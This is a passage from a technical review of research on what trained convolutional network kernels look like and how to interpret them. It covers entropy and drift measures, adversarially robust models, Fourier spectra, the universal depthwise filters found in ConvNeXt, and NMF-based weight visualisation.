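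This would explain uncertain answers better than it explains patternless weights. A discriminator that could once recognise poor fakes must have learned something, and a harder task doesn't by itself return its weights to their random starting values. The starting noise may instead have remained throughout training, as it can when weight decay is weak or absent, with a fairly small learned pattern on top. Or the kernels may be structured but so varied that their shares are even, like those of the one-pixel kernels above.

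Comparing the trained kernels with their initial values would help decide between these explanations. So would replacing them with new random kernels of the same variance and measuring how well the discriminator still recognises early, poor fakes. The collection has only seven discriminators, too few to establish how discriminators behave in general. But together with the accurate classifiers whose kernels stayed frozen at random values, they show that high entropy doesn't prove training failed.

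### Comparing one network with another

Two layers can have the same entropy but contain quite different patterns. To compare the patterns, Gavrikov and Keuper described every rescaled kernel as a mixture of the same nine components. For each component, they made a histogram of the amounts used in each of two groups of kernels. They measured the difference between the two histograms with a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their drift score is the sum of these differences, with more weight given to components that explain more of the variance, and it is 0 when the distributions are identical.

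Retraining a ResNet-9 from different random starts gave drifts below 0.00053, while retraining MobileNet v2 gave drifts of up to 0.026. Drift was also small between most tasks and most kinds of image, and negligible within a family of architectures trained for the same task. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that a network can be pre-trained on almost any dataset that is large and varied enough, even if its images look nothing like those of the final task.

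The measure cannot establish that conclusion. Shuffling all the kernels within each layer of a trained network would leave its entropy, sparsity and drift unchanged, but the network would almost certainly stop working. A kernel's contribution depends on which channels it connects, and these measures ignore the connections. Very different networks can therefore have similar collections of kernels.

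The sample is also lopsided. Of the 647 models, 555 are classifiers, including 355 ImageNet classifiers. Only one model was trained on plants, and the handwriting models were all deliberately too large for the task. In the smaller collection of 391 models, kernels seemed to differ noticeably between tasks, and super-resolution networks, which sharpen images, seemed to be a strong outlier, but the collection contained only one such network. With four of them in the larger collection, Gavrikov and Keuper found that drift was mostly independent of the task, and singled out the discriminators instead.

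Only the upper entropy threshold is based on a simulation. Gavrikov and Keuper found no general cut-off for low entropy or high sparsity and recommend choosing one case by case. When they tried excluding degenerate layers, they used limits of 0.5 for entropy and 0.14 for sparsity, based on averages in their own data. They found no clear correlation between the share of degenerate layers in a group and its drift from other groups, and suspect that this is because the thresholds are poorly justified. The analysis is also restricted to 3×3 kernels, so it leaves out the larger first-layer kernels of many ImageNet models, which are the easiest to check by eye.

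### Kernels in adversarially robust models

*CNN Filter DB* also includes models trained to resist adversarial examples. Compared with ordinary ImageNet classifiers, they had almost no sparse kernels in their deeper layers and higher entropy at every depth. The two groups also used different architectures, so robustness wasn't the only difference between them.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) made a fairer comparison in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*. They collected 71 robust models with 13 architectures and trained an ordinary counterpart for each architecture, except for ImageNet, where they used existing models because their own training gave poor results. They also removed sparse kernels before computing entropy. The first principal component accounted for 67% of the variance in the ordinary models, while the variance was spread more evenly in the robust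 ones.

The gap between the two kinds of model shrank as the dataset became harder:

| Dataset | Drift between robust and ordinary kernels | Accuracy of ordinary models, clean images | Accuracy of robust models, clean images | Accuracy of robust models, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 92.2% | 86.9% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 72.7% | 62.2% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.01 | 78.5% | 60.7% | 30.8% |

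Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that adversarial training is a harder problem and so occupies capacity that would otherwise go unused. A harder dataset would have the same effect, which would explain why ordinary ImageNet models already have varied kernels. Those models are still easy to fool, so varied kernels aren't sufficient for robustness. The study doesn't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training, because some of the robust models had used extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked. The ImageNet models also had fewer kernels, averaging about 2 million each compared with 9 million for CIFAR, which could account for part of the smaller gap.

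The study also measures *orthogonality*, which is 1 minus the average absolute cosine similarity between the filters in a layer. Orthogonality rose with depth almost until the end in robust models, but eventually declined in ordinary models. Gavrikov and Keuper treat low orthogonality as redundancy. But because the measure uses absolute values, it counts a filter and its negative as copies, although opposite pairs like those in AlexNet aren't redundant.

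Ordinary and robust kernels differed most clearly in the first layer and near the end of the network. In the last layer, many ordinary kernels looked like simple blurs, while robust ones had more structure. In the first layer of the CIFAR models, many robust kernels only combined the colour channels at a single position. Gavrikov and Keuper think these kernels work with the ReLU to apply a threshold. For example, if a kernel has a central weight of 1, eight zeros and a bias of −3, the output after the ReLU is 0 for a pixel of 1 and stays 0 if an attacker raises that pixel to 2. The same change to a pixel of 6 raises the output from 3 to 4. Plots of the responses in one robust network showed perturbations disappearing from parts of the image, such as the background.

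*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) had already described robust networks in which the first layer reduced to thresholding filters, with only three filters not zero. Such a layer is extremely sparse by the definition above, so although robust models may be less sparse overall, not every layer is. One-pixel kernels are also hard to reconcile with the smooth first-layer kernels that Wang and colleagues found in their robust networks, because a single strong weight surrounded by zeros is not smooth. The form of a robust first layer probably depends on the network and the training method.

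### Fourier spectra

Entropy describes a whole layer but doesn't identify the patterns in it. A *Fourier spectrum* describes how strongly one kernel responds to waves of each length and direction. To compute it, one pads the kernel with zeros to the size of the layer's input and applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the padded kernel as a sum of waves. Convolution then becomes multiplication, so the strength of the output at each frequency is the strength of the input times the kernel's value at that frequency.

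Three kernels from earlier examples give the following responses to patterns that vary between −1 and 1 (or are 1 everywhere, for the flat image):

| Kernel | Flat image | Vertical stripes, wavelength 4 pixels | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, with rows (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2), (1, 2, 1) | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Vertical edge | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Checkerboard, with rows (1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 9 |

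The blur kernel is a *low-pass* filter, because it passes broad patterns and removes fine ones. The checkerboard kernel is a *high-pass* filter. The edge kernel, like a Gabor filter, responds to a middle range of wavelengths in one direction, and its spectrum has two bright spots on opposite sides of the centre.

The strengths alone don't record where the light and dark parts of a kernel are, so a kernel and its negative have the same spectrum. But the method works for any kernel size and can separate some cases that entropy can't. For example, a one-pixel kernel has a perfectly flat spectrum, while a single random kernel has an uneven one.

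Subel, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling*, used spectra to study what changes when a network adapts to new data. Simulating a turbulent fluid in full detail takes a lot of computation, so simulations often use a coarse grid and estimate the effect of eddies too small for the grid to capture. Subel and colleagues trained networks with 11 convolutional layers to make that estimate. Each hidden layer had 64 channels and therefore 4,096 kernels of 5×5 weights.

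The networks made poor estimates for flows unlike those in their training data. One test raised the Reynolds number, which is higher when viscosity matters less and the flow has finer eddies, from 1,000 to 100,000. Another changed the scale at which an outside force stirred the fluid. A third switched from decaying turbulence to turbulence sustained by a force. *Transfer learning*, which retrains part of an existing network on new data, fixed the problem in all three cases with a tenth of the original number of samples.

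Retraining the second layer worked best here, although the usual advice is to retrain the layers nearest the output. In one case, retraining the fifth layer as well helped somewhat more. Retraining the tenth layer did not make the simulation more accurate in the case that began with decaying turbulence, but it corrected most of the error in the case with a new stirring scale.

Subel and colleagues found no useful physical interpretation of the raw 5×5 kernels. When they grouped the kernels by spectrum, they found low-pass, high-pass, band-pass and Gabor filters. They then measured how much each kernel's spectrum changed after retraining, although by Parseval's theorem the raw weights would give the same ranking. Only a few kernels had changed much. In the second layer, most of these had been nearly inactive and became clear low-pass filters. In the tenth, the most-changed kernels became more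 complicated filters, some of them high-pass.

This difference matters because the new flows required changes to the large-scale patterns in the network's output. One new low-pass kernel in the second layer changed the responses only at large scales, as expected from its spectrum. Retraining the tenth layer barely altered the large-scale part of the last hidden layer's responses. These results are convincing evidence that retraining the second layer succeeded because that layer could learn low-pass filters. Copying only the few changed kernels into the original network would test this more directly.

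In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper questioned the common practice of leaving early layers unchanged when adapting a network, because classifiers differed from one another in their first layers as well as their last. The turbulence networks are one case where retraining an early layer was clearly better, although Subel and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their flows and architecture.

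In *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models*, Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) extended the method to simulated ocean currents. Some flows had eddies with no preferred direction, and others had strong east–west jets. The second-layer kernels fell into the same low-pass, high-pass and Gabor groups for both types of flow, and the Gabor filters had no dominant orientation. The kinds of kernel in that layer therefore didn't reveal which flow the network had learned.

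Retraining did change the kernels measurably. Darman and colleagues compared the frequency at which each second-layer kernel responded most strongly before and after retraining on a new flow. When that frequency stayed the same, the response there usually grew stronger, and when it changed, it often moved towards broader patterns. They acknowledge that some kernels have several strong peaks, which this method reduces to one. Zero-padding can also make spectra look more orderly than the kernels are, because it turns 25 weights into a smooth map with thousands of values. Even a random 5×5 kernel produces broad bright patches, so a count of low-pass or Gabor filters is most informative when compared with the same count for random kernels.

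## Do kernels in deep layers have recognisable shapes?

In many recent networks, kernels have recognisable shapes even in the last layers, including small spots, edges and crosses. These networks use *depthwise convolution*, which applies one kernel to each channel separately, and a later step mixes the channels. Standard convolution filters and mixes the channels in a single step, and its deep kernels mostly look patternless when drawn one at a time.

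### One spatial kernel per channel

Let *X*ⱼ be the input channels of a layer. A standard convolution has a separate kernel for every pair of input and output channels, while a depthwise-separable layer has one kernel per input channel, followed by a 1×1 convolution with weights *W*ᵢⱼ:

$$\text{standard: } Y_i=\sum_j K_{ij}*X_j, \qquad \text{separable: } Y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}\,(K_j*X_j).$$

In the separable layer, every output channel receives the same spatial pattern from channel *j*, only at a different strength. With 96 input channels, 96 output channels and 7×7 kernels, the standard layer has 9,216 kernels and 451,584 weights. The separable layer has 96 kernels with 4,704 weights, plus 9,216 weights for mixing channels.

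Much of the evidence comes from ConvNeXt, an image classifier from 2022, and its successor ConvNeXt V2. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) points out that the depthwise convolution is the only step in a ConvNeXt block that combines neighbouring positions. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has three blocks with 96 channels, three with 192, nine with 384 and three with 768. That makes 6,624 spatial kernels, few enough to draw them all.

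### Gaussians and their derivatives

Most of the recurring shapes resemble a few functions from image processing. The simplest is the *Gaussian*, a spot that fades evenly in all directions:

$$G_\sigma(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

As a kernel it blurs, and σ sets how widely. Subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one gives a *difference of Gaussians*:

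$$D(x,y)=G_{\sigma_1}(x,y)-G_{\sigma_2}(x,y),\qquad \sigma_1<\sigma_2.$$

With σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2, the value is 0.119 at the centre, 0.061 one pixel away, −0.003 two pixels away and −0.011 three pixels away. This is an *on-centre* pattern, a light spot in a dark surround, and its negative is *off-centre*. The values sum to zero over the whole plane, so a flat area produces no response.

The first and second horizontal derivatives of a Gaussian are

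$$\frac{\partial G_\sigma}{\partial x}=-\frac{x}{\sigma^2}G_\sigma, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 G_\sigma}{\partial x^2}=\left(\frac{x^2}{\sigma^4}-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)G_\sigma.$$

The first is light on one side and dark on the other. The edge kernel from the earlier examples is a coarse version of it with the sign reversed. The second is a dark bar between two light ones. Neuroscientists have long used the same functions to model cells in the retina and visual cortex.

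### Sorting a million kernels

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected over a million trained kernels of each of two sizes, 7×7 and 5×5. They left out each network's first layer, which is a standard convolution. They subtracted each kernel's mean and scaled the kernel to norm 1. For each size, they then trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code.

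Here the code was a single number between 0 and 1, so the possible reconstructions form one continuous series of patterns. Babaiee and colleagues drew 500 evenly spaced members of the series and labelled ten stretches by hand: on-centre and off-centre spots, crosses of both signs, first derivatives of both signs in two directions, and second derivatives of both signs.

Each kernel was matched to the closest of 10,000 reconstructions. It counted as classified if the cosine dissimilarity between the two (1 minus their cosine similarity) was below 0.3, or below 0.2 for 5×5 kernels.

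| Network (7×7 kernels) | ImageNet accuracy | Kernels classified |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 83.0% | 97.33% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 82.1% | 95.21% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 86.3% | 82.08% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.8% | 80.71% |
| MogaNet Small | 83.4% | 78.87% |
| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.64% |

A similarity of 0.7 is a loose match, because about half of a kernel's squared norm (1 − 0.7² = 0.51) can belong to something other than the pattern. It is still far above chance for unsmoothed noise, since a random 7×7 kernel typically scores only about 0.14 away from zero against any one pattern. Smoothed random kernels would be a fairer baseline, because smooth patterns resemble one another more. The classified share also seems to include kernels that match unnamed stretches of the series, which the study labels "others".

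Babaiee and colleagues suggest that more accurate models have more regular kernels. ConvMixer has both the lowest accuracy and the smallest classified share, but ConvNeXt V2 Huge is the most accurate network in the table and has a smaller classified share than ConvNeXt Tiny or ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. A version of Huge trained on more images reached a classified share of 92.41%, so the amount of training data seems a better explanation than accuracy.

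In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, on-centre and off-centre spots are the most common shapes overall, but crosses become more frequent with depth and make up nearly all the named shapes in the last layer. Babaiee and colleagues have no firm explanation for the crosses. Adding a horizontal Gaussian ridge to a vertical one gives a similar shape, but the learned crosses have a stronger centre. EfficientNet-B4, with 5×5 kernels, has far fewer crosses, so crosses are not a necessary feature of deep layers.

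The autoencoder fitted 3×3 kernels poorly, so Babaiee and colleagues sorted those with k-means instead and again found spots and edges. This is weaker evidence for separate kinds of kernel, because k-means divides data into however many groups the user chooses, whether or not the data has distinct groups.

### Structure without clusters

Kernels can also have much in common without falling into separate groups. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, studied how the weights within depthwise kernels vary together. A 9×9 kernel has 81 weights, so a layer's covariances form an 81×81 table. In trained ConvMixers and ConvNeXts, the weights varied most near the centre, and neighbouring weights tended to rise and fall together. The patterns were more spread out in deeper layers, except near the end of the network.

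From these observations, Trockman and colleagues built a formula that requires no trained network. For pixels *p* and *q*, measured from the kernel's centre, it amounts to

$$\operatorname{cov}(p,q)=\tfrac12\Big[\big(z(p)+z(q)\big)\,c(p,q)-z(p)\,z(q)\Big],$$

where *z*(*p*) = exp(−|*p*|²/2*s*) is large near the centre and *c*(*p*, *q*) = exp(−|*p* − *q*|²/2*s*) is large for pixels close together. (Distances wrap around at the kernel's border, and software has to adjust the resulting table slightly to make it a valid covariance.) The parameter *s* grows with depth.

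With *s* = 1, the variance is 0.50 at the centre, 0.42 one pixel away and 0.01 three pixels away. The correlation is 0.40 between the centre and its direct neighbour, and −0.24 between two pixels on opposite sides of the centre. Random kernels with these statistics therefore often look like blurry spots or edges.

Trockman and colleagues drew kernels from this distribution and trained ConvNeXt-Tiny on ImageNet for 50 passes:

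| Starting kernels | Kernels frozen | Kernels trained |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random weights | 64.17% | 75.99% |
| Random weights with the constructed covariance | 75.21% | 77.11% |

The frozen kernels with the constructed covariance came within a point of the accuracy of ordinary training, although they had never been fitted to images. But the formula worked poorly for 3×3 kernels, and it lowered the accuracy of the smaller ConvNeXt-Atto when the kernels were trainable. With 150 training passes, its advantage as a starting point for ConvNeXt-Tiny shrank to 0.07 points.

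The distribution is a single Gaussian, so it has no clusters. Smooth weights concentrated near the centre therefore seem to provide much of what training adds to independent random kernels, even without a short list of shapes. This may be why ConvMixer has the covariance structure even though barely half its kernels fit the autoencoder's series. The statistics also carry over between networks. For kernels larger than 3×3, a 256-channel ConvMixer did better with covariances from a 32-channel version than with those from a network of its own size.

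### Replacing thousands of kernels with eight patterns

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2024) made the stronger claim that there are general sets of kernels for visual data, and that depthwise kernels tend to converge to them regardless of dataset, task or architecture. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) then narrowed the claim to a single set of eight patterns.

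Their test replaces each trained kernel *f* with *af*′ + *b*, where *f*′ is one of the candidate patterns and *a* and *b* are single numbers. For a pattern whose weights sum to zero, the best fit in squared error is

$$a=\frac{f\cdot f'}{\lVert f'\rVert^2},\qquad b=\text{the mean of } f.$$

For example, the pattern (−1, 0, 1) fits the kernel row (1, 2, 5) best with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2.67, which gives (0.67, 2.67, 4.67). The program tries every candidate and keeps the one with the smallest error.

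Because *a* can be negative, a pattern and its negative count as one. Adding the constant *b* to all 49 weights adds *b* times the sum of the values beneath the kernel to the output, so *b* does more than an ordinary bias. Each replacement kernel is therefore a mixture of one pattern and a flat square.

Babaiee and colleagues took 50 evenly spaced reconstructions from another one-number autoencoder as candidates and narrowed them down with a *greedy search* on ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. At each step they measured accuracy without each remaining pattern in turn, then discarded the one whose removal lowered accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left. They then added four close variants of each of the ten best, searched again and stopped at eight, just before accuracy fell steeply.

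The table shows ImageNet accuracy after replacement, with no retraining:

| Patterns available | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny (6,624 kernels) | ConvNeXt V2 Huge (49,632 kernels) | HorNet Small (17,232 kernels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kernels | 83.0% | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| 50, evenly spaced | 75.4% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| 25, evenly spaced | 66.9% | 80.4% | 80.9% |
| 10, evenly spaced | 1.0% | 2.0% | 70.5% |
| 8, from the greedy search | 76.7% | 82.8% | 78.1% |
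| 8, random | 0.10% | 0.09% | 1.0% |

The results for Huge and HorNet are the most impressive because the search used neither network. Losing only 3.5 points after replacing 49,632 kernels is strong evidence that most of those kernels are close to a few shapes. Using eight random patterns instead reduced Huge to chance level, but random patterns are a weak baseline.

The ten evenly spaced patterns are a harder test of the claim. They came from an autoencoder trained on real kernels, but both ConvNeXt networks in the table lost nearly all their accuracy with them. HorNet Small still reached 70.5%, so the networks differ in which details they need. ConvNeXt evidently depends on fairly exact versions of some shapes, so a realistic set is not enough.

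Some of the eight patterns differ only slightly. Four have a light pixel above, below, to the left or to the right of a dark one. Two are broader first derivatives, one horizontal and one vertical. The seventh is a sharp spot, with a weight of 0.98 at the centre and no weight above 0.07 in magnitude elsewhere. The eighth is a slightly softer spot, with 0.92 at the centre and about 0.15 at the four nearest pixels. The cosine similarity between the two spots, calculated from their printed weights, is 0.91. Under the 2024 cut-off, either would have counted as a match for the other, but the search kept both. A high share of classified kernels therefore doesn't guarantee that one can replace the kernels with their nearest named shapes.

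Babaiee and colleagues also trained networks with the eight patterns frozen in the depthwise layers, where only the bias terms could change. HorNet Tiny reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for the original. On small datasets, the frozen patterns did better than learned kernels. ConvNeXt Femto, a small network, reached 66.4% on Oxford Pets (3,680 training images of cats and dogs), compared with 36.3% with learned kernels and 56.0% with frozen kernels from ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, it scored 96.3% with the eight patterns and 96.9% with learned kernels. Good fixed kernels seem to help most when there are too few images to learn kernels from.

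### Idealised versions of the eight

Are the eight patterns really Gaussians and derivatives, or do they only look similar? Lindeberg and colleagues tested this with *scale-space theory*, which studies images at different levels of blur. The theory derives Gaussian smoothing and its derivatives from a few requirements, for instance that blurring must not create new structure. On a pixel grid, the counterpart of the one-dimensional Gaussian is

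$$T(n;\sigma)=e^{-\sigma^2}I_n(\sigma^2),$$

where *n* is the distance from the centre in whole pixels and *Iₙ* is a modified Bessel function, a standard function available in mathematical software. Multiplying a horizontal *T* by a vertical one gives the two-dimensional kernel.

Lindeberg and colleagues modelled the softer spot as *T* and the sharper one as a sharpening filter, which subtracts a multiple of the second derivatives from the original pixel. They modelled the two broad edge patterns as *T* followed by a centred difference, (−½, 0, ½), and the four narrow ones as *T* followed by a one-sided difference such as (0, −1, 1).

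The one-sided differences may explain why none of the eight is a second derivative. Subtracting (−1, 1, 0) from (0, −1, 1) gives the second derivative (1, −2, 1). But Lindeberg and colleagues caution that the depthwise kernels act on different channels, so a later layer never combines the kernels themselves this way. The argument applies only loosely, to the whole population of kernels.

The idealised patterns worked much less well than the extracted ones when they replaced the kernels of a trained network. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, without retraining, they gave between 60.97% and 65.70% accuracy across six ways of choosing their widths, compared with 76.7% for the extracted patterns. The irregular details of the extracted patterns evidently matter when the network's weights have already adapted to them.

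After training with frozen kernels, the gap almost vanished, with both sets of patterns coming within 0.25 points of fully learned kernels (averaged over three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.09 points). This is good evidence that the formulas are sufficient for this network. But Lindeberg and colleagues used a fully trained network to decide which channel should get which pattern, and took the idealised network's other starting weights from a pretrained model.

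The assignments are also very uneven. Of the 6,624 kernels, 4,176 matched the soft spot best and another 915 matched the sharpening filter. At the fitted width of about 0.6, the soft spot gives its four nearest pixels only 18% of the centre's weight. So about three-quarters of the kernels best match a pattern that, apart from the constant *b*, mostly passes its channel through with a little blurring or sharpening. When training could adjust the widths, the soft spots' widths spread out widely, but accuracy rose by only 0.06 points.

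The evidence for universality is limited. The replacement tests covered only two network families, ConvNeXt V2 and HorNet, which both use 7×7 depthwise kernels and were trained on ImageNet. The studies of the eight patterns also share authors. ConvMixer would be a better test of whether the patterns work outside these families, because 43% of its kernels had no match even at the loose cut-off.

### Do deep features specialise?

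The idea that every layer has general kernels seems to contradict an older result. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly split the ImageNet classes into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first *n* layers of the A network into a new one, froze them and trained the remaining layers on B. If the copied features were general, the new network should do as well as one trained entirely on B.

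The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Copying the third as well reduced accuracy slightly, and copying four to seven layers reduced it more. Accuracy fell more when A contained man-made objects and B natural ones.

A control experiment showed that specialisation was only part of the cause. When Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from the B network and retrained the rest on B, accuracy still fell if they stopped copying after layers 3 to 6, especially 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that retraining could not recover. After layers 6 and 7, this effect had mostly disappeared, and specialisation accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. The network closely followed AlexNet, in which those two layers are fully connected and have no spatial kernels.

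In their hypothesis paper, Babaiee and colleagues repeated the man-made/natural test with ConvNeXt Tiny but copied only the depthwise kernels. Accuracy on natural objects was 86.9% with or without copied kernels, and stayed the same when they repeated kernels from only the first three layers through the rest of the network. Shuffling all the kernels across layers lowered it only slightly, to 86.2%.

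Babaiee and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that deep filters specialise. But Yosinski and colleagues copied and froze whole filters, including the weights that mix channels, whereas Babaiee and colleagues froze the spatial kernels and trained all the channel mixing on the new task. A simple separable layer with 384 channels has 18,816 spatial kernel weights and 147,456 mixing weights. The ConvNeXt result therefore shows that spatial kernels are general, but the features could still be specialised.

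Babaiee and colleagues' tests on ResNets are a closer comparison because they copied whole convolutional layers. ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its original accuracy with all 49 layers transferred, while the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less. They argue that if depth caused specialisation, the deeper network should have lost more. ResNet-50 may also have kept more accuracy because a larger network has more features, so enough of them are useful for the new classes.

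They also reversed the procedure on ResNet-18, freezing the late layers and training the early ones. By the reasoning used in 2014, the results would suggest that the early layers are specialised and the late ones general. This supports the caution drawn from the control experiment that a drop in performance after freezing can come from disrupting how layers work together.

Transfers between datasets support a qualified version of the hypothesis. ConvNeXt Femto scored 52.4% on Oxford Pets with frozen kernels from an earlier network trained on the same images. Kernels learned from photographs of food raised accuracy by 9.5 points, and those from hand-drawn sketches by 11.5. Kernels from Pets lowered accuracy on food from 87.3% to 78.2%. The size of the source dataset seems to have mattered more than its subject. If kernels converged regardless of dataset, those from Pets should have worked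 as well on food as kernels learned from food, so convergence probably requires enough varied images.

To find out whether the specialisation is in the channel mixing, Babaiee and colleagues transferred only the 1×1 weights. Accuracy usually fell even when the weights came from the same dataset, dropping from 96.9% to 87.7% on CIFAR-10. Specialisation can't explain that loss, since the task had not changed, and they acknowledge that the test doesn't settle the question.

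### General kernels in specialised units

A kernel describes a spatial arrangement, but its input channel determines what is being arranged. Suppose one channel responds to fur and another to sky, and both have a kernel with rows (−1, 0, 1). The first kernel responds where fur begins towards the right, and the second where sky does, so two kernels that look identical when drawn detect different things. The next 1×1 convolution can combine the fur boundary with a channel for eyes to produce a unit that is useful mainly for recognising dogs.

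The network built by Linse and colleagues used the same 16 kernels in every layer, yet its optimised inputs still contained recognisable flowers and faces. This is possible because the information about content is in the channel mixing, which affects an optimised input but doesn't appear in a drawn kernel.

The kernel can still help check an optimised input. In the fur example, the optimised input for the kernel's own output should show fur on the right and something else on the left. If it shows fur everywhere, the search has probably missed the best arrangement, or a regulariser has hidden it. This check is weaker for a whole ConvNeXt block, because the block mixes many kernel responses and adds the result to its own input.

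## How can kernels between hidden layers be read?

A kernel between two hidden layers shows where a response in one learned detector excites or inhibits another, so reading it requires knowing what both detectors respond to. There are also too many kernels to inspect one by one, with 256 for each output unit in AlexNet's third layer alone. The connection that matters may also run through an intermediate layer, in which case no single stored kernel contains it.

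*Visualizing Weights* collects methods that its team developed for all these problems while studying InceptionV1. It compares weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program, which are complete and exact but operate on values that have no names.

### Compressing the input channels to three colours

The simplest method in *Visualizing Weights* reduces a unit's input channels to three, so that its weights can be shown as a small colour image, like those of a first-layer filter. It uses *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF), which approximates a table of numbers as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries.

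Take a unit with kernels one pixel wide and three pixels high, and four input channels:

| Position | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In every row, B's weight is twice A's and C's is twice D's. Two groups of channels are therefore enough, one with the proportions (1, 2, 0, 0) and the other with (0, 0, 2, 1):

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&4&0&0\\1&2&2&1\\0&0&4&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0&0\\0&0&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

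The first table on the right gives the amount of each group at each position. If the first group is shown in red and the second in green, the unit appears as a strip that is red at the top, dark yellow in the middle and green at the bottom.

Real weights can be negative, so Voss and colleagues use a one-sided version of NMF that requires only one of the two smaller tables to be non-negative. Suppose C and D inhibit the unit at the top, with weights of −2 and −1. The top row is then twice the first group minus the second, and the minus sign is in the table of positions.

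The match is exact here but approximate in a real layer. A unit with 5×5 kernels and 256 input channels has 6,400 weights, while three groups provide only 75 + 768 = 843 numbers to reproduce them. A careful reader would check how much of the squared weight the three colours account for.

The colours are partly a convention. Doubling a group's amounts and halving its channel weights leaves the product unchanged, so the relative brightness of red and green is arbitrary. The order of the groups is arbitrary too, so red in one unit's picture may not stand for the same channels as red in another's. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) used a heuristic to keep the colours consistent across units.

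One could use a singular value decomposition (SVD) instead. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) defines one for a whole convolutional layer and uses its largest components to find the features that matter most to the network. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) flattens the spatial positions into one dimension, as in the table above, and applies SVD to separate them from the channels.

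For the small example, SVD also gives two components. In the first, every row is (1, 2, 2, 1), as if each channel excited the unit equally at every position. The second corrects this by adding (1, 2, −2, −1) at the top and subtracting it at the bottom. The components sum to the same table, but NMF shows directly that A and B belong at the top, while with SVD the reader has to cancel one component against the other to see this.

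Voss and colleagues show the coloured grids for ten units in a middle layer of InceptionV1, and the grids have clear spatial structure. They recommend the method as a quick check that units are learning something, but admit that it reveals little about the units' role in the network.

### Why single kernels look random and factorised ones don't

These pictures seem to contradict a figure by Babaiee and colleagues, which shows random samples of kernels from all layers of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. These networks use standard convolutions, and the researchers described their kernels as uninterpretable compared with the patterned kernels of depthwise networks. But Petrov and colleagues found obvious horizontal bands when they factorised the last convolutional layers of VGG19, ResNet50 and InceptionV1.

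Both observations can be correct, because a pattern shared by hundreds of kernels may be too weak to see in any one of them. Suppose a unit has 256 kernels of 3×3 weights, each the sum of the same pattern at norm 0.3 and independent noise at norm 1. A single kernel then has a cosine similarity of about 0.29 to the pattern, which is less than two random 3×3 kernels typically reach. In the sum of all 256 kernels, the pattern has norm 76.8 and the noise only about 16, so the similarity rises to 0.98. NMF is more flexible than a plain sum because it also estimates how much each channel should count.

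The samples also differ, because Babaiee and colleagues drew kernels from every layer and the bands appear in the last layers. A random draw also contains many weak connections, because most of a unit's weights are small.

To check that a factorised pattern is shared between channels, one can shuffle the positions within each kernel, using a different shuffle for each, and factorise again. If the pattern is shared, it should disappear. The layers may still have spatial structure even though, as Babaiee and colleagues rightly say, kernels in these networks are hard to read one at a time.

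### Labelling channels with optimised inputs

Colours show where a unit's inputs matter, and Voss and colleagues use feature visualisation to show what those inputs are. They fix the output unit, pick the input channels with the largest absolute weights, and draw each kernel next to the optimised input for its input channel. A row of these kernels describes one unit, and a grid can show every connection between two families of units, such as early and later curve detectors.

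In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used this method to study how InceptionV1 recognises dog heads. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored sets of units, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each set inhibits the other, and later units respond to both directions. Some intermediate units respond to a head with a neck, and the kernels connecting head detectors to them are excitatory only on the side where the head should be. An optimised input might show a head and a neck together, but the kernel shows that their arrangement matters.

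The labels can also be wrong. The ordinary optimised input for the fur unit in *Feature Visualization* looks like a dog's head, and anyone who labelled the unit that way would misread every kernel that leads out of it. Labelling is safer when it also draws on photographs that strongly activate the input channel. A labelled kernel is not independent evidence for the optimised input of its output unit, because the labels and that optimised input depend on the same search method and probably the same regulariser.

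### Optimised inputs for positions and groups

Feature visualisation works for any weighted sum of units, so it can also summarise all the kernels at one position. Let *hₖ*(*x*) be the response of input channel *k* to image *x*, and let *w*ₚₖ be its weight at position *p* of the kernel. The search then maximises

$$\sum_k w_{pk}\,h_k(x).$$

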